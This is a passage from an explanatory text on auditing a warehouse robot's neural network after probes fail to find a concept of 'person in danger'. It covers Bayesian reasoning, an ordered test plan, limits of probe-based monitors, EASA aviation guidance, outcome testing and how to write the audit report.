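So the failure raises the probability of absence only from 15 to 29 percent. Mismatch is now the likeliest explanation, at 35 percent.

Next she runs a better test. She first confirms that her method can find a similar concept in the same network, then trains a probe with a hidden layer on more data. This one fails too. The table shows both updates:

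| Explanation | At the start | Chance of first failure | After first failure | Chance of second failure | After second failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe can read it | 50% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.3 | 6% |
| Nonlinear encoding | 15% | 0.9 | 26% | 0.2 | 11% |
| Mismatch | 20% | 0.9 | 35% | 0.4 | 28% |
| Absent | 15% | 1.0 | 29% | 0.95 | 56% |

If a linear probe can read the concept, the chance of failure rises from 0.1 for the first test to 0.3 for the second, even though the second test is better. In that case the first probe missed a concept it could have read, so something probably went wrong, such as a bug in the labelling code, which the second test also uses. If the concept is absent, the chance of failure is slightly below 1, because a stronger probe might compute danger by itself and succeed even though the robot never computes it.

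After two failures, absence is the most likely explanation, but one of the others still has a 44 percent chance of being right. The two failures multiply the odds of absence by about 7. An auditor who started at 5 percent, with the other explanations in the same proportions, would now be at 27 percent, and one who started at 50 percent would be at 88. Getting from 15 to 95 percent would require multiplying the odds by about 108. Two more equally informative failures would bring the total factor only to about 50.

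The result also depends on the figure for mismatch. Because the second probe uses the same labels as the first, someone could argue that it was just as likely to fail under a mismatch, and raise the probability of that failure from 0.4 to 0.9. The probability of absence then reaches only 41 percent, and the probability of mismatch is 47 percent. The auditor should therefore change the labels before training a third probe.

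### An order of tests

It makes sense to begin with tests that are cheap and could invalidate everything after them. For the warehouse robot, a reasonable order is:

1. **Positive control.** The auditor probes for "a shelf blocks the way within two metres", using the same scenes and method. The robot reliably stops for shelves, so its network must carry this information. If the probe misses it, she should repair the test before going on. A success makes a general fault in the data or the code unlikely.

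2. **Layer sweep.** She repeats the probe on every layer and at several moments before the predicted accident. The sweep makes it unlikely that she looked in the wrong place.

3. **Stronger probe.** She adds a small hidden layer, then a larger one. Yetman passes on a suggestion by Harding to choose the smallest successful probes within each family, so that the probe does as little of the work as possible. If one succeeds, she trains the same probe on the raw sensor data to see whether it needed the network at all. If none does, the common nonlinear encodings become unlikely.

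4. **Relabelling from the robot's viewpoint.** Her label counts a worker as in danger even when the threat is a forklift at the other end of the hall. The robot's training penalised only its own collisions. She therefore tries "someone will be in my way before I can stop". A success shows a mismatch with the original label. A failure rules out only the new label she tried.

5. **Splitting the concept.** She trains separate probes for a person in view, a person in the robot's path, a forklift heading for someone and an unstable load above someone. The robot may represent the first two well and the others not at all.

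6. **Unsupervised search.** She trains a sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, and looks for features that are active mainly in dangerous scenes. This may reveal a distinction that nobody thought to label, such as "something is moving erratically". Finding nothing rules out very little. Yetman cites evidence that in language models probes detect representations more reliably than this kind of search does.

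7. **Intervention.** She has no direction to edit, because no probe found one, but she can copy activations between scenes. She takes two scenes that differ only in whether a worker steps out, and in which the robot brakes in one and drives on in the other. Then she copies part of a layer from the braking scene into the other. If the robot now brakes, those activations carry something that matters to its decision, whatever the probes found.

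8. **Behavioural test.** She checks whether the robot reacts correctly in many new pairs of scenes that differ only in the danger. If it does, it must draw some relevant distinction, and she should go back and look for it.

Copying activations can also change nothing, and this result is hard to interpret. Yetman compares it to a house that burns down when a grease fire and a lightning strike happen at once. Both are causes, but preventing one makes no difference because the other is enough to burn the house down. The robot may likewise carry the same warning along two routes, which the auditor can check by changing both at once.

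A failed behavioural test doesn't show that the agent lacks the concept either. Maha might have an accurate map and still not reach the school because of roadworks. The robot might detect the worker but brake too late, or it might never have been trained to react to that kind of danger.

This order is for finding out why a probe failed. If the company only needs to decide whether to let the robot out among people, it can't leave the behavioural test until after the other seven.

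### What each explanation means for safety

If the concept is absent, the robot can't follow a rule stated in terms of it. The company may adopt the rule "stop when a person is in danger", but nothing in the present network could trigger it. Mahran shows that if a system can't tell two situations apart and no response is right for both, it must get one of them wrong. The robot will therefore either keep driving when it should stop or stop when it should keep driving.

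Yet the robot can still cause the harm, because a shelf that falls on a worker does the same damage whether or not the network registered the worker. The absence of the concept rules out only harm that depends on it, such as the robot speeding up because it expects someone in danger to jump aside. It doesn't rule out ordinary accidents, which are probably the larger risk in a warehouse.

The whole machine may be able to make a distinction that its network can't. Mahran points out that what a system can distinguish depends on where one draws its boundary, for example around a bare model or around the model with its tools. The robot might have a separate scanner that cuts the power when a person comes within a metre. The machine would then stop for people, even though the network would be no better at detecting them.

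Nonlinear encoding creates a different problem if the company uses linear probes to monitor the network during operation. The monitor would miss information that the robot uses. This may be harmless if the robot uses the information to brake. But if the robot has learned that people jump aside, the monitor would give no warning when the robot used the information to drive at them. The company might then take the lack of warnings as a sign that the robot is operating safely.

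If the robot's concept differs from the human concept of danger, a monitor built on the robot's concept will fire in the wrong situations. Suppose relabelling gives the auditor an excellent probe for "someone will be in my way before I can stop". Installing it as a danger alarm would be a mistake, because people need a warning about danger to themselves. The alarm would go off whenever the robot crept up to a packing station where a worker was waiting to unload it, and stay silent when a worker stood beside its route under an unstable load.

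Such errors can remain hidden for a long time if the two concepts coincide in the training data. Yetman describes an example from language models, where Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes meant to detect whether a statement was true. The probes' accuracy ranged from 72 to 97 percent on six sets of statements, but it fell sharply on negated versions of the same statements, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently learned something that accompanied truth in the original sets.

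If the probe was too weak, the auditor has learned almost nothing about the robot. A better probe may still give the company a usable monitor.

A device that detects people and stops the motors without using the robot's network would help under all four explanations. It needs a different view of the warehouse, though, because a second camera mounted beside the first will also miss a worker hidden behind a shelf.

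### What aviation regulators ask for

Regulators have begun to set out what evidence they want about systems that learn from data. A detailed example from aviation is the second issue of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and EASA describes it as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance. It doesn't apply to warehouse robots or cars, which have their own standards, such as ISO 21448 and UL 4600. Those standards may treat evidence from inside a network differently.

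EASA starts with what it calls learning assurance. The applicant has to show, through how they manage the data, training and tests, that the system performs its intended function under the conditions they designed it for. EASA considers it impractical to explain the system without learning assurance, but acknowledges that this assurance may not make the inner design of a complex model, such as a neural network, transparent enough.

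Applicants therefore have to identify who needs explanations, why they need them and which methods will provide them. The explanations should at least clarify the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the system has no unintended behaviours. EASA mentions methods such as visualising activations and searching for the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network, so an applicant can submit evidence from internal representations. Probes are not on the list, but their omission doesn't exclude them, because EASA calls the list illustrative and says that it applies mainly to image networks.

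This evidence supports learning assurance but can't replace it. A company could use a successful probe to help explain its system's behavior, but it would still have to demonstrate that the system performs. EASA's objectives for explanations also set no threshold for when a failed search for a concept would count as evidence that the system lacks it.

For a system in operation, EASA wants checks on whether its inputs and outputs stay within their specified limits, and an indication of its confidence. Applicants must also provide a way to record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. These requirements don't include recording activations, but investigators who have all the inputs and an exact copy of the network can usually recompute them. They could then probe the robot's state in the seconds before it hit someone.

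EASA has since published draft specifications on the trustworthiness of AI (November 2025), which it presents as a response to the EU's AI Act. The aviation news report *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (AIN, 2025) mentions plans for a second proposal in 2026. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a third issue of its concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and explores more advanced automation. These changes would bring the guidance much closer to covering a machine like the warehouse robot.

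In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests questions that regulators could ask applicants, including what the system should not be used for, how the applicant selected and labelled the data, and whether the evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. Auditors can't answer any of these questions from a failed probe, but it can help them choose which edge cases to test.

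### Testing outcomes instead of concepts

The company can test outcomes without knowing what concepts the agent has. It counts collisions and near misses, and its own staff decide what qualifies as danger. For these tests, it doesn't matter whether the network divides scenes by "person in danger", "obstacle ahead" or something nobody has a word for.

Their main weakness is the number of trials they need. Suppose the robot meets a person n times without an accident, and the meetings are independent. The highest accident rate p that is still compatible with this at the 95 percent level satisfies

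(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 meetings without an accident, the accident rate could still be 3 in 10,000. In a warehouse with 1,000 meetings a day, that would mean an accident roughly every three days. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the company would need about three million accident-free meetings. A simulator can produce that many, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulator is, and the test will never include a kind of accident that nobody programmed into it.

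Pairs of scenes get more information out of each trial. In one scene a worker stands behind a barrier and the robot should drive on. In the other the barrier is missing and it should stop. If the robot can't distinguish them, a fixed response will be wrong in one. If it chooses at random and stops with probability q, its chance of being right in both is

q × (1 − q) ≤ 1/4

Mahran uses this calculation for a different test. With five independent repetitions of each scene, a robot that cannot distinguish the two scenes has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of responding correctly all ten times. If a robot passes, it almost certainly distinguishes them, but it may do so by the colour of the barrier. The testers should therefore change the colour, the lighting and the worker's clothes. Otherwise the robot may do well only until such details change, just as Maha's right turns work only until something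 blocks the usual road.

Behaviour is also weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. Mahran shows that tests of behaviour alone can't establish this unless the system displays every distinction it draws. Even a robot that isn't hiding anything may represent danger and never act on it, because its training didn't reward it for doing so. If the company later retrains it to save time, the robot might start using the distinction, and the earlier test results would no longer apply.

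The auditor's failed probe is probably most useful for choosing test scenes. Suppose probing for each part of the concept separately suggests that the robot represents people in its path but not unstable loads. The testers should then place dummies under unstable loads to see whether the gap in the probe results matches a gap in the robot's behaviour.

### What the audit report should state

"No representation of danger found" doesn't let a reader distinguish a broken label from a blind robot. A useful report on a failed probe would state:

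- the exact labelling rule, whose viewpoint it takes, and how many labels were wrong in a sample checked by hand
- the version of the network, the layers and moments probed, and the warehouses that the scenes came from
- every probe the auditor tried, including the ones she abandoned, with the amount of training data for each
- the floor, the ceiling and the probe's score, with their margins of error, and whether the auditor chose the inputs for the floor before seeing any scores
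- the result of the positive control and how closely it resembled the target concept
- the results of any interventions and behavioural tests, including those that changed nothing
- which explanations remain, roughly how likely the auditor thinks each is, and what those estimates assume

If an estimated floor is far below chance, Garg advises against dividing by the headroom and reports the raw score instead. He also cites evidence that interpretations which hold on familiar data can fail when the data change systematically. A result from one warehouse may therefore not hold in another with narrower aisles.

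The report should also say whether any safety claim depends on the concept being absent. Auditors can check this by asking whether the case for running the robot would still hold if someone later found the concept. If it would not, a 56 percent probability of absence is not enough to support it. The discovery would change little for a case that rests on a separate scanner and thousands of tested scenes.

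For the warehouse robot, the auditor might write:

A linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer predicted "person in danger" no better than the number of people in view did. Both probes detected blocked paths in the same network. The network may lack the concept of a person in danger, encode it in a form we did not test, or divide scenes into different categories than ours. We draw no conclusions from this result about how the robot behaves near people.
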